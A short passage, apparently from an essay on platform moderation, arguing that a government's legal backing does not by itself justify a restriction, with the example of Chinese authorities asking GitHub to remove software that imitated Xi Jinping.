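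A government's backing is also not enough to justify a restriction. When the Chinese authorities asked GitHub to remove software that imitated Xi Jinping, they cited a public law against harming national honor. That law suppressed satire that people elsewhere have a right to publish, so GitHub had good reason not to apply it outside China.
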